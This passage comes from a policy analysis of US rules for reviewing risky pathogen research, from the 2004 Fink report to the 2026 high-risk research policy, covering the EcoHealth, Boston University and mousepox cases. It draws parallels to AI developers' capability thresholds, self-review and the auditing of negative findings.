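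### Two projects under every rule

Two imaginary projects, both federally funded, show how much the trigger for review affects which research is reviewed. The first team wants to know whether a highly pathogenic avian influenza virus could become able to spread among mammals. The second wants to recreate an extinct animal virus related to smallpox, hoping to make a better vaccine. The 2012 list included the smallpox virus but not its relatives. The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

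| Rule | Avian influenza project | Extinct relative of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (recommendation only) | Covered, as work on transmissibility and host range | Not covered unless the work also had one of the seven aims |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | Covered: listed agent, listed effect | Not covered: the agent is not on the list |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Covered if the virus would probably spread widely and cause severe disease in people | Probably not covered |
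| Unified policy, 2024 | Covered, probably in the stricter Category 2 | Covered only if the virus could cause a pandemic |
| High-risk research policy, 2026 | No federal funding if the team seeks greater transmissibility and serious harm could follow | No federal funding if serious harm could follow, including through what others might learn |

The influenza project qualifies under every rule, and any reasonable trigger would cover it. Reviewers had this kind of experiment in mind for most of the period. The 2012 list doesn't cover the other project because it doesn't name that project's virus, even though recreating an extinct agent was one of the seven effects. Under the 2026 policy, the recreation itself meets the outcome test, so the remaining question is about the consequences. The virus might be harmless to people, but if the work made it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, a reviewer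 could reasonably treat that as an information hazard.

### Evidence on the trade-off

The fullest official criticism of the list-based rules came from the National Academies in 2017. They said that DURC policy missed security concerns in newer fields, including synthetic biology, genome editing, computational modeling and the isolation of new microbes and toxins. They also said it might constrain research on select agents and potential pandemic pathogens more than security required. An organism's name is only a rough guide to the danger of an experiment, so a list will exempt some dangerous projects and slow down some harmless ones.

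An outcome test corrects this only if people can predict outcomes reasonably well and in roughly the same way. The same 2017 findings give reason to doubt that they can. The committee concluded that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity and that their training rarely covered it unless they worked with select agents. Experts also held "fundamentally divergent views" about the threat and had no agreed framework for assessing risk. Those disagreements would affect any test that depends on what relevant experts would expect. A virologist who knows how often such experiments fail may call an outcome highly unlikely, while a security specialist who thinks about the worst case may not.

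The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from 2025, when President Trump's May order defined dangerous gain-of-function research by its effects. The core of the definition, as the University of Maine quotes it, covered research that alters a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". NIH then told grant holders to check their own work and began to suspend projects. By July, the American Society for Microbiology was protesting on behalf of 40 organizations that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, some for research that scientists had long considered essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

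虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports 40 paused projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The drafters of the 2024 policy had explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off their Category 1 list. Tuberculosis projects may have stood out because they often involve drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes. The pause also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

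These suspensions show that people tend to apply a vague test broadly when the penalty for missing something is much greater than the penalty for stopping too much. They do not prove that outcome tests are unworkable, because officials were working under an order with short deadlines, before anyone had written guidance or set up a review body. Nor does pausing a project mean that officials found it dangerous.

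Companies that make DNA to order are going through a similar change. Until October 2026 they had to look for orders that resembled sequences on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that from 13 October the federal standard requires them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Officials had likewise adopted the research policy's broader test before explaining how to apply it.

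### Reactions to the 2026 wording

Microbiologists mostly objected to the breadth of the new definitions. ASM (2026) called the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written". That line determines whether a project is reviewed or loses its funding, so scientists who can't tell where it falls have a strong reason to avoid research near it. The society also complained that the policy suggested some research was "dangerous" even though scientists had followed all existing safety guidance. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

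Lipsitch has campaigned for tighter control and had praised the 2024 policy for being specific. Even he said the ways agencies might carry out its replacement "range from too permissive to too restrictive". An agency that took "significant negative societal consequences" to mean a pandemic would ban very little, while one that included any costly outbreak on farms might ban a great deal.

Research institutions were more concerned with the volume of work. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, told members of a federation of biology societies that the policy shifts the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. UCLA (2026) advised its scientists that the policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents used in life-sciences research. Lawyers gave a similar warning in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain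 Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), telling institutions to check all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences projects, including those nobody considers risky. A laboratory that studies yeast could have ignored the old rules, but it now needs somebody to consider whether its work is covered and record the answer.

Supporters of the ban regard its breadth as a strength. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), written for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology, points out that most of the seven categories come from the Fink report, which he thinks officials neglected. He also welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain cases, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences will produce. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director argues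 more simply that the policy is the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives.

Wain-Hobson is right about lists, and the missing coronaviruses are a good example. But his point supports a broad trigger for review more than a broad trigger for a ban. Projects caught unnecessarily by the 2012 policy usually faced a risk assessment and perhaps a plan to reduce the danger, whereas a scientist can lose the grant if officials misjudge a project under the 2026 policy. Most of the objections arise because the government kept nearly the same seven effects, removed the list that had limited them and made the consequence much more severe.

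### Lists and outcomes in AI

The computing thresholds in AI law work like lists. Under California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a company can calculate whether the law covers it, often before training starts, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model is. But like the name of an organism, the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order addressed one known gap, much like the special review of H5N1 experiments.

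Frontier developers' own capability thresholds are closer to outcome tests. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This threshold describes the feared outcome itself and applies to a model of any size. But someone has to judge what counts as "meaningful" help, and testers cannot measure it by letting amateurs build a weapon. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

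AI developers have an advantage over biologists because they can test a finished model many times before releasing it and revise their estimate as the results come in. A virologist has to predict the result before doing the experiment, because the experiment may create the danger. The disadvantage is that each AI company writes its own threshold and can change it. The government writes the biological definitions, which have faults but apply to every federally funded laboratory.

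A government could combine the two triggers, as the EU does in its definition of systemic risk. Developers then have a clear threshold to work from, and officials can still deal with a dangerous model that falls below it. The capability test can be vaguer if the consequences of meeting it are mild. If a doubtful test result only obliges a company to send a confidential report, an overcautious reading burdens the company fairly little. An overcautious reading was a much greater burden for the tuberculosis researchers, whose projects were still on hold more than a year after NIH suspended them.

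## Who reviews the research: scientists, their institutions, funders and an outside board

In American biology, the scientist who wants to do a project has usually been the first to assess whether a trigger applies to it, followed by a committee at the scientist's institution and then the agency that would fund the work. For the riskiest projects, a further panel advises the agency. The government has changed this process several times since 2014, but the funding agency has always made the final decision on whether to pay.

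An imaginary proposal shows how the chain of review works. A university team wants NIH money to find out why a highly pathogenic bird-flu virus makes some mammals much sicker than others. One or two of its experiments might make the virus more dangerous, though that isn't the team's aim.

### The university's committee

Under the 2014 policy, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge of the grant) first checked whether the project used one of the 15 listed agents, such as highly pathogenic bird flu. If it did, she had to send the project to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people, with her own view of whether it might produce any of the seven listed effects. The committee checked her view and then decided whether the work met the full definition of dual use research of concern (DURC).

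If the committee decided that a project was dual use research of concern, the university and NIH agreed on a risk mitigation plan. The plan might add safety measures, change an experiment or set terms for sharing the results, and the committee had to review it every year. If the committee decided that the project was not dual use research of concern, the university still had to tell NIH if the project involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. If the scientist and the committee saw no listed effect, the university reported nothing to NIH.

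The committee therefore had more power than its place in the chain suggests. NIH had to approve the plan, but there was a plan only if the committee had found DURC. If the committee mistakenly found none, the review usually ended at the university.

### The funding pause and the P3CO panel

In October 2014, the government paused funding for selected work on influenza, SARS and MERS, taking the decision about whether it should continue away from universities. It stopped new money for the work and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. According to press accounts at the time, 21 projects were halted. NIH later let 10 of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS, so even during an emergency stop, officials soon had to judge projects individually.

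During the pause, NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits of such research. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) complains that NIH commissioned the study only after the controversy began, and that the study dealt mainly with biological risks. The criticism of the timing is fair, because NIH had been funding the work for years before it asked for a full assessment.

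The pause ended in December 2017, when the federal health department adopted its P3CO framework. Under that framework, the bird-flu proposal would first have gone through NIH's ordinary scientific review. If it scored well enough for NIH to consider funding it, NIH staff would have asked whether the team could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they would have referred it to a committee in the health department, NIH's parent body.

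The departmental committee considered, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident. It could recommend that NIH fund the research, reject it, or fund it with changed experiments or extra safeguards, and NIH then decided. The 2014 policy still applied at the university, so a team might face both reviews.

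### What the panel saw

Only three or four projects reached the departmental committee, according to published counts. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, describes the total as "a handful" and says the panel let almost all of them go ahead without modification.

NIH may have referred few projects because experiments likely to create a pandemic pathogen are rare, but it may also have held back projects that the committee should have seen. The committee's record can't settle the question because the committee saw only what NIH sent. Nobody outside the funding agency routinely checked the rest, so there is no reliable figure for how many projects NIH should have referred but didn't.

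The best-known project that NIH never referred to the review panel was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that supported bat-coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff concluded that the work could not reasonably be expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, partly because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. Critics think the panel existed to examine projects like this one. NIH had chosen and funded the project, and it also decided that the project needed no outside review.

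The framework exempted other work from referral. Disease surveillance and vaccine development did not count as creating an enhanced pathogen, even if a vaccine project involved a virus that would otherwise have qualified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the framework in January 2023. Funders had to refer work that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen, but the department had given them no standard for what that meant. Two officials could disagree about the same proposal, and the department would never see it if the official handling it decided it didn't need referral. GAO also found that the department had told scientists and the public too little about who conducted the reviews and how. It recommended that the department write a standard and share more information.

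NSABB approved its own recommendations later the same month. It recommended that scientists and institutions identify risky work before a proposal reached the funder. NIH staff would then no longer be the only people looking for it. The board also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines, publishing more about departmental reviews, and combining the DURC and pandemic-pathogen rules into one system.

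The unified policy of 2024 followed much of this advice. Scientists would have assessed their own proposals against both of its categories, institutions would have confirmed the assessments, and work in the stricter Category 2 would also have gone to a departmental review. But as Reason notes, funding agencies would still have decided which experiments qualified for that review. The policy never took effect, so nobody knows whether more projects would have reached the panel.

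### How institutions apply the rules

Universities have to enforce these rules on their own researchers. Gillum and colleagues summarize several studies of how universities enforce laboratory rules in general. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey found in 2023 that high-status principal investigators often resist safety requirements, which makes compliance uneven. Gray and Silbey found in 2014 that rank, expertise and working relationships often determine whether people follow a rule in substance or only on paper. More sympathetically, Evans and Silbey attribute some noncompliance to rules that researchers consider badly designed or impractical.

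A committee reviewing the bird-flu proposal might face all of these pressures, especially if the applicant brought in a large share of the university's grants. The committee may also get little help from the rules. At Gillum and colleagues' October 2024 workshop, participants said funding agencies had not explained how they would carry out the new policy, what a risk mitigation plan should contain or what inspections would involve. One said the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also expected to do the extra work without extra money.

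This evidence explains why committees might make mistakes, but not how often. To measure that, outsiders would have to reassess a sample of the projects that committees had cleared. Neither the 2014 policy nor the P3CO framework made such reassessment a routine part of oversight.

### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Under the 2026 policy, the principal investigator must decide before applying whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. Attesting that it is neither is called a negative attestation. An official designated by the university must certify that the application is accurate and truthful. The university must also attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's attestation is correct.

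A scientist or institution that deliberately makes a false attestation can lose federal research funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The U.S. Government also wants every award to state that compliance is "material" to its decision to pay, using a term from the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim, and lets a whistleblower bring the case and keep part of the money. A colleague who knows that an attestation is false would therefore be able to sue and have a financial reason to do so.

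The bird-flu team would probably have to declare potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The scientist and the university's committee would then write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before she applies for funding. If the agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the committee must also produce a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

The purpose of that plan has changed since 2014. The old plan set out how a team could do DURC safely, while the new one must set out how the team will change its experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. Under the policy's definition, the plan is not for carrying out potential DGOF research either. This is confusing, because the teams that write these plans are proposing potential DGOF research. The drafters presumably want teams to redesign the work until it is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research.

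The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it may fund and looks for risky work that scientists and universities have missed. It sends potential DGOF projects to a new independent review body, which will serve all federal agencies. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". Its members will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defense agencies will be able to share information with them.

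The body is not fully independent, because the funding agencies will set it up and its members will include government officials as well as outside experts. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, which is more than the health department disclosed about its P3CO reviewers. But it only makes recommendations, and no clause explicitly stops an agency from funding potential DGOF research against the body's advice. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, however, which could make such a decision embarrassing.

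Agencies can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the research responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, but only if its potential benefits exceed its potential risks. An agency head must therefore judge whether they do, which is the main question in the review, before the reviewers have considered it.

If the project is funded, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan, and the agency must approve any changes to it. Agencies also report each year to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the budget office. FASEB's *Washington Update* lists these reports among the new obligations, along with attestations that scientists and institutions must sign.

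| | 2014 policy | P3CO framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first identifies the work | Scientist, then university committee | Funding agency | Scientist and university, with a check by the agency |
| Time to notify the funder | 30 days after the committee's review | Not applicable | Before the award: the scientist attests before applying |
| Time to produce a risk plan | 90 days for a draft after a finding of DURC | No fixed period | No fixed period, but before outside review |
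| Time for government review | 60 days to settle the plan | No fixed period | 90 days where practicable; 30 if expedited |
| Final decision on funding | Funding agency | Funding agency | Funding agency, which may not fund DGOF research |

This chain still exists largely as written policy. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance to institutions by 17 November. No public announcement of either had surfaced by 4 December, although agencies could have appointed the body without publicizing it. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged projects as paused.

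The delay could last into the new year even if agencies and universities meet their January deadline. Agencies have 120 days to issue guidance to institutions but 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance on their own procedures. Universities have until the same date to set up their committees, so the bird-flu team could complete its application before anyone is in place to review it.

### Auditing the answer "no"

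The most original part of the 2026 policy is a random audit of projects that nobody has flagged as risky. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of all negative attestations. Earlier panels reviewed work that someone had already identified as risky, but this audit could find work that everyone had missed or that a scientist had concealed.

If the body audited a quarter of attestations, it would have a one-in-four chance of selecting any single false one. If a scientist filed four false attestations, the chance of selecting at least one would be 68% (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 19% if the body audited only 5%. The auditor would still have to notice what was wrong with the proposal.

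Random audits would also give officials the error rate that earlier systems lacked. If the body checked 200 negative attestations and found four wrong, officials could estimate that about 2% of all negative attestations were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. They could then compare universities or fields and see whether new guidance reduced the errors. Auditing only suspicious cases might catch more offenders, but it wouldn't let officials estimate the overall error rate.

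The policy does not guarantee any audits, since it states only that the body "may" conduct them and sets 25% as a maximum. Resources are also a problem, because NIH alone has typically funded around 10,000 new research projects a year. Auditing a quarter of those would mean some 2,500 audits for a body that must also finish its full reviews in about three months.

The policy also leaves unclear which attestations the body will receive. Under one sentence of the policy, agencies must send it "all negative and positive" attestations "on all potential DGOF research or IROC proposals being considered for funding" (IROC is the policy's category for risky research abroad). On a narrow reading, the body would get negative attestations only for proposals that someone already considered risky, and its audit would miss the ordinary proposals where an overlooked danger is most likely. The body's power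 to audit "all negative attestations" suggests that the drafters meant something broader. The guidance could easily clarify which reading applies.

### The case for outsiders, and for insiders

The main argument for outside review is that everyone else involved has a stake in the decision. A university gets money with each grant, including a contribution to its overheads, so a committee that blocks a project costs its own employer income. The 2026 policy excludes committee members with a conflict of interest over the research, but it can't remove the university's financial interest. The applicant also helps the committee write the analysis of her own project.

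Funders have a different conflict of interest, because an agency that has made a line of research a priority will find it hard to conclude that the work was too dangerous to support. Wain-Hobson points to a newspaper article of December 2011 in which the director of NIH and two senior colleagues defended bird-flu experiments that the agency had funded and whose results were not yet published. Virologists who depended on NIH grants then had an obvious reason to stay out of the debate. Wain-Hobson goes further and argues that virologists could not express an opinion, which he calls a "global omertà", but scientists argued about the experiments in public throughout the following year.

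Republicans on the House energy committee investigated a plan for mpox experiments at the NIH institute for infectious diseases. They concluded in June 2024 that the institute could not be trusted to oversee its own pathogen research. The health department maintained that the disputed experiment had never taken place.

The argument for internal review is that only insiders know enough to judge. Whether an experiment is likely to make a virus more dangerous may depend on details that few people outside the specialty understand. The university also knows the laboratory, its staff and its record of accidents. An outside panel without that knowledge would have to rely on the applicant's account or refuse whatever it didn't understand. The suspended tuberculosis grants suggest that such refusals are a real danger.

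However, a virologist who knows a virus extremely well may have little idea how someone might misuse the results. The National Academies found in 2017 that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity. It is probably better for insiders to supply the facts and for people with no stake in the grant to make the judgement. This is harder in a small field, where the best-qualified outside reviewers may be the applicant's collaborators or rivals, or hold grants from the same agency.

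The 2026 policy adopts about half of that arrangement: outsiders will advise, but the funder will decide. Some members of Congress want to go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review among the options before Congress, and GAO notes that two bills introduced in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. Such a board could refuse funding, and the funding agency could not simply overrule it. Reason observes that public oversight outside the funding department would need an act of Congress.

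### AI developers as their own reviewers

A frontier AI developer does the work of the scientist, the university and the funder. Its employees design the tests for dangerous capabilities, run them and decide whether the results cross a threshold the company set. Some companies have an internal committee that resembles an institutional review entity. At OpenAI, for example, a safety advisory group makes recommendations on dangerous capabilities, which the company's leaders can reject. The conflict of interest is more direct than at a university, because a finding of danger may delay the company's main product.

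Some parts of the biological review chain have rough equivalents in AI. Large developers send risk summaries to California, and signatories of the European code submit model reports. Both documents put a company's judgement on record, much as an attestation does. California also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The European code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

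AI developers have no equivalent of the separate funder. NIH can refuse to pay for the bird-flu project, and the team would then have to find other money or give up. A developer's investors could in theory do the same, but they have no public duty to consider the danger, and they stand to gain from the release. No American body is required to review a doubtful model within 90 days and publish an annual account of its recommendations. Companies publish their own test results, so readers learn what the developer concluded but usually not whether an independent reviewer agreed.

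The audit of negative findings is the most useful part to copy. A developer's conclusion that its model falls below a dangerous threshold is the AI version of a negative attestation, and no government routinely checks a random sample of these conclusions. The Commerce Department's AI center comes closest, because its staff can test a model whatever the developer has concluded, but only if the company submits it. The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a model itself, though it is meant to do so when a company's information is insufficient or there is a particular risk to investigate.

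An AI auditor would need to repeat the tests as well as read the company's report. A model may appear incapable because testers gave it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions, and a company that hopes for a low score has little reason to try harder. The auditor would need a version of the model without its usual refusals, and enough skill to get the best performance out of it. That access is risky because the auditor could learn how to misuse the model or leak what it finds.

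Even so, the job would be easier in some ways than auditing biologists. An auditor can run the same test on the same model many times, while someone reviewing a grant proposal can only predict what an experiment will do. There would also be far fewer cases to check. A few companies release perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year, so an audit office could check every negative finding about biological weapons or major cyberattacks, rather than only a quarter of them.

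## When an experiment turns out more dangerous than planned

Reviewers approve an experiment because they predict it will be safe, and sometimes they are wrong. The first person to find out is usually a scientist who depends on the grant funding the experiment. If the organism is still in the laboratory, the scientist has only a result to report, not a theft, loss or release. The duty to stop work and report such a result is the closest thing in the biological rules to a capability report in AI.

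### Mousepox, 2001

Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra wanted to control plagues of mice with a vaccine that would make the animals infertile. To try to make one, they altered the mousepox virus, which is related to smallpox but is not known to infect people. The altered virus instead killed mice of a type that normally survives mousepox, as well as many that the team had vaccinated against the disease. This raised the worry that someone could make smallpox deadlier in a similar way and that existing vaccines would then fail.

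The team had no American-style policy on dual-use research that specified whom to inform. According to press accounts from the time, they consulted Australia's defence department before submitting a paper. New Scientist reported the work in January 2001, and the Journal of Virology published it the following month. The scientists said they wanted to warn others that such a result was possible. Officials heard about the finding before the public did, but only because the scientists chose to consult them.

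Later that year, two colleagues, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal that earlier research had already pointed to the result. Their paper was titled *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*. This is a problem for any duty to report unexpected results, because what a team foresees depends partly on what it has read.

### The duty in the 2014 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) covered unexpected results. A scientist had to tell her university's review committee "as soon as" work with a listed agent produced one of the seven listed effects, whether or not she had aimed for it. The university then had to tell the funder within 30 days of the committee's review. Work that the committee found to be dual use research of concern (DURC) was not supposed to continue until the funder had approved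 a risk mitigation plan.

The policy set no time limit for the committee's review, so the 30 days might not begin until weeks after the result. The work did not have to stop until the committee reached its finding. The Canberra virus killed vaccinated animals, which plainly fits one of the seven effects, but the policy would not have covered the result even in an American laboratory, because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents.

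The policy kept the consequences of reporting an unexpected danger fairly mild. It stated that the DURC label "should not be seen as a negative categorization" and did not generally mean that the research should end. A scientist who reported such a danger could expect delay and paperwork, but she would probably keep her project.

Many grants also contain an older, vaguer duty. According to the National Academies, most federal grants for unclassified technical work require recipients to limit the circulation of any results they believe should be classified and to contact the relevant agency. The government therefore relies on the recipient's judgment to learn of such results.

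### EcoHealth: a number in the grant terms

A funder can also add a reporting duty to a single grant and tailor it to the experiment. NIH did this for EcoHealth Alliance's bat-coronavirus project in Wuhan, which NIH staff had decided not to send for outside review. The fullest account is the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

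In May 2016, NIH staff read EcoHealth's annual progress report and suspected that the funding pause applied to the work. EcoHealth replied that its altered viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. It also proposed that if any of them grew faster than certain benchmarks, it would immediately stop all experiments with that virus, tell its NIH program officer and help decide what to do next. NIH agreed in July and let the project continue.

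In June 2018, NIH issued terms for the grant's fifth year that required EcoHealth to notify two NIH officials immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as natural strains, a difference of one "log". NIH chose this threshold because others had used a tenfold increase as a signal to reconsider an experiment's aims or safety measures.

The Wuhan laboratory was studying whether bat coronaviruses circulating in China could infect people. One altered virus made mice sicker than the original virus did, and six of the eight mice infected with the altered virus died. According to PolitiFact, its viral load was 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the original, which would be far above the benchmark. NIH (2021) later described the finding to Congress as "an unexpected result" that the researchers had not set out to produce.

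NIH and EcoHealth disagree about when NIH was told. NIH says it first learned from EcoHealth's fifth-year progress report, which was due at the end of September 2019 but arrived on 3 August 2021. NIH's rules gave its staff 30 days to follow up on a late report, but the auditors found no sign that anyone asked for this one until July 2021. They concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research.

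EcoHealth blamed NIH's online system. It said that it had uploaded the report in July 2019 but that the system had locked it out because NIH had just renewed the grant. It also said that NIH staff then failed to answer its questions, and that it took the renewal as a sign that its paperwork was in order. The auditors found a draft from that month but no evidence that EcoHealth had complained of trouble with the system. EcoHealth also still had to file the report after the renewal. In a letter to EcoHealth, Lauer (2021), the NIH official in charge of outside grants, explained that the agency treats the interim report filed with a renewal application as the report for the old grant's final year.

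EcoHealth's main defence was that it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it emailed to NIH in April 2018 and discussed with NIH staff by telephone that July. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment. In November 2021 it asked for the laboratory's original notebooks, and EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute but got no reply. By then EcoHealth had little leverage, because NIH had ordered it 18 months earlier to stop paying the institute.

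The reporting duty failed to alert NIH promptly, whichever account is right. NIH either had the data for more than three years without noticing that they might matter, as EcoHealth's account implies, or, by its own account, received a result about two years or more after it should have.

EcoHealth also denied that the result met the benchmark. The laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genome, which include those in dead and incomplete particles. Virologists usually measure growth by counting infectious virus. The difference appeared only early in the experiment and had gone by the end. The experiment involved few mice, and nobody had repeated it. These are reasonable scientific points, and the auditors did not try to judge them. But the notice was supposed to let NIH take part in the debate about what the result meant while the work was still going on.

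The auditors agreed with NIH that a progress report is not immediate notice. But they found that NIH had never clearly defined how or by when EcoHealth should give such notice, and they recommended that it do so. NIH agreed and promised to act within 90 days. In July 2026, more than three years later, this was the only one of the audit's 15 recommendations still listed as open on the HHS Office of Inspector General's tracking page, *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards*.

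The consequences for EcoHealth were slow but severe. In October 2021, NIH gave it five days to hand over all its unpublished data from the grant (Zimmer and Mueller, 2021). On 15 May 2024, the federal health department (HHS) cut it off from federal funding (*Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2024). The department's reasons included EcoHealth's alleged failure to tell NIH that the viruses "appeared to grow beyond permissible thresholds", as quoted in the conservative magazine The Federalist (*HHS Strips EcoHealth Alliance of Federal Funds Over Reckless Coronavirus Research*, 2024).

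HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) then set the exclusion at five years from the date of the suspension, under a catch-all rule that covers any cause serious enough to affect an organization's "present responsibility". According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), the department had amended its case in December 2024, so the late notice may not have been decisive.

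NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiments in either report were associated with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic's origin is a separate question and remains unresolved.

### Boston University: more dangerous than what?

In October 2022, a team at Boston University posted a study of why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than the original strain. The team had made a virus with features of both, which killed 80% of infected mice, compared with none for omicron and all for the original strain.

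The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, but NIH's infectious-disease institute had not known about it. Emily Erbelding, a division director there, told the health news site STAT that the team had not described these experiments in its grant applications or made clear in its progress reports that it might be enhancing a potential pandemic pathogen. She said the institute would have wanted to discuss the work beforehand and decide whether it needed departmental review.

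Boston University replied that it had not been required to notify NIH, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIH money had only helped to develop some of the tools. It also denied that the virus had gained any function, arguing that it was less deadly than the original strain, and said its scientists would have stopped and reported the work if they had seen evidence of such a gain. NIH said it would look into whether its rules had applied. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the study in January 2023.

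Both sides had a reasonable argument, because nobody had specified in advance which virus to compare the new one with. It was much more lethal than omicron but somewhat less lethal than the original strain. EcoHealth's terms had avoided this problem by naming natural strains as the baseline. The 2014 policy didn't help, because none of the 15 agents it covered was a coronavirus.

### The 24-hour rule

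The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy sets a deadline for reporting "immediately", but only for the most serious cases. If federally funded research "may meet" the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the scientist must halt it at once and, within 24 hours, notify the funding agency, the university's committee and the official the university has designated for such matters.

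A scientist whose work turns out to be *potential* DGOF research should also halt it and inform the funder, but she has no deadline, and she and the committee first analyze the risks and benefits. A scientist who is unsure which category applies therefore has a reason to choose the milder one.

| | 2014 policy | EcoHealth's grant | 2026 policy, potential DGOF | 2026 policy, DGOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
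| Trigger | Listed effect in a listed agent | Growth more than ten times that of natural strains | Work could potentially have a listed outcome and serious consequences | Work "may meet" the DGOF definition |
| When work stops | After the committee finds DURC, until a plan is approved | At once, under the 2016 terms | When the scientist recognizes the risk | At once |
| Who must be told | University committee, then funder | Two NIH officials | University committee and funder | University official, committee and funder |
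| Deadline | "As soon as" for the scientist; 30 days after review for the university | "Immediately", undefined | None | 24 hours |

The new deadline would have prevented EcoHealth from treating an annual report as immediate notice. It might not have settled the argument over whether the virus had crossed the reporting threshold, because the policy gives no number and names no baseline. The policy also doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours begin when the scientist sees the data, when she first suspects what they mean, or when a colleague confirms it. She might need weeks to repeat the experiment, so the rule makes sense only if officials expect many of these notices to be false alarms.

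Boston University's argument about money would be stronger now, because the 24-hour duty is listed among the rules for federally funded research. If a university that receives federal funds pays for a project from another source, it reports any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder once a year. The 2014 policy was stricter for listed agents. It required the university to notify NIH within 30 days of its review, even if the project used no federal money.

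A "failure to recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous gain-of-function research can bring the loss of current grants and up to five years without new ones, the same penalties as a deliberately false attestation. The wording covers honest mistakes as well as concealment. That should encourage researchers to examine their results closely, but it could also punish a team like the one in Canberra for failing to foresee what others thought predictable.

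A scientist who reports promptly can also lose funding. If the funder agrees that the work is DGOF research, the funder can no longer pay for it, and the policy does not guarantee that she will keep the rest of the grant. Suppose she has three grants of equal size. Reporting the result costs her one, while hiding it risks all three. Considering only the money, she does better on average by hiding it unless the chance of being caught is above one in three. The ban on new funding lowers that threshold, and most scientists would also think about their reputations and the danger itself. Still, the 2014 policy did not make this choice so stark.

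Nothing in the record shows that EcoHealth or the Boston team kept quiet out of fear. The cases are also a poor sample, because each became public after somebody wrote the result down. A scientist who put a worrying sample in the freezer and moved on to another project would leave no such written record.

### Surprise as the ordinary case in AI

Results like these are exceptions to a biologist's plan, but AI developers plan to find out what a model can do, because training doesn't give them a reliable list of its abilities. They learn most of these abilities from tests after training, and users sometimes discover more once the model is on sale. A reporting duty written for rare surprises would therefore become part of the normal work of releasing a model.

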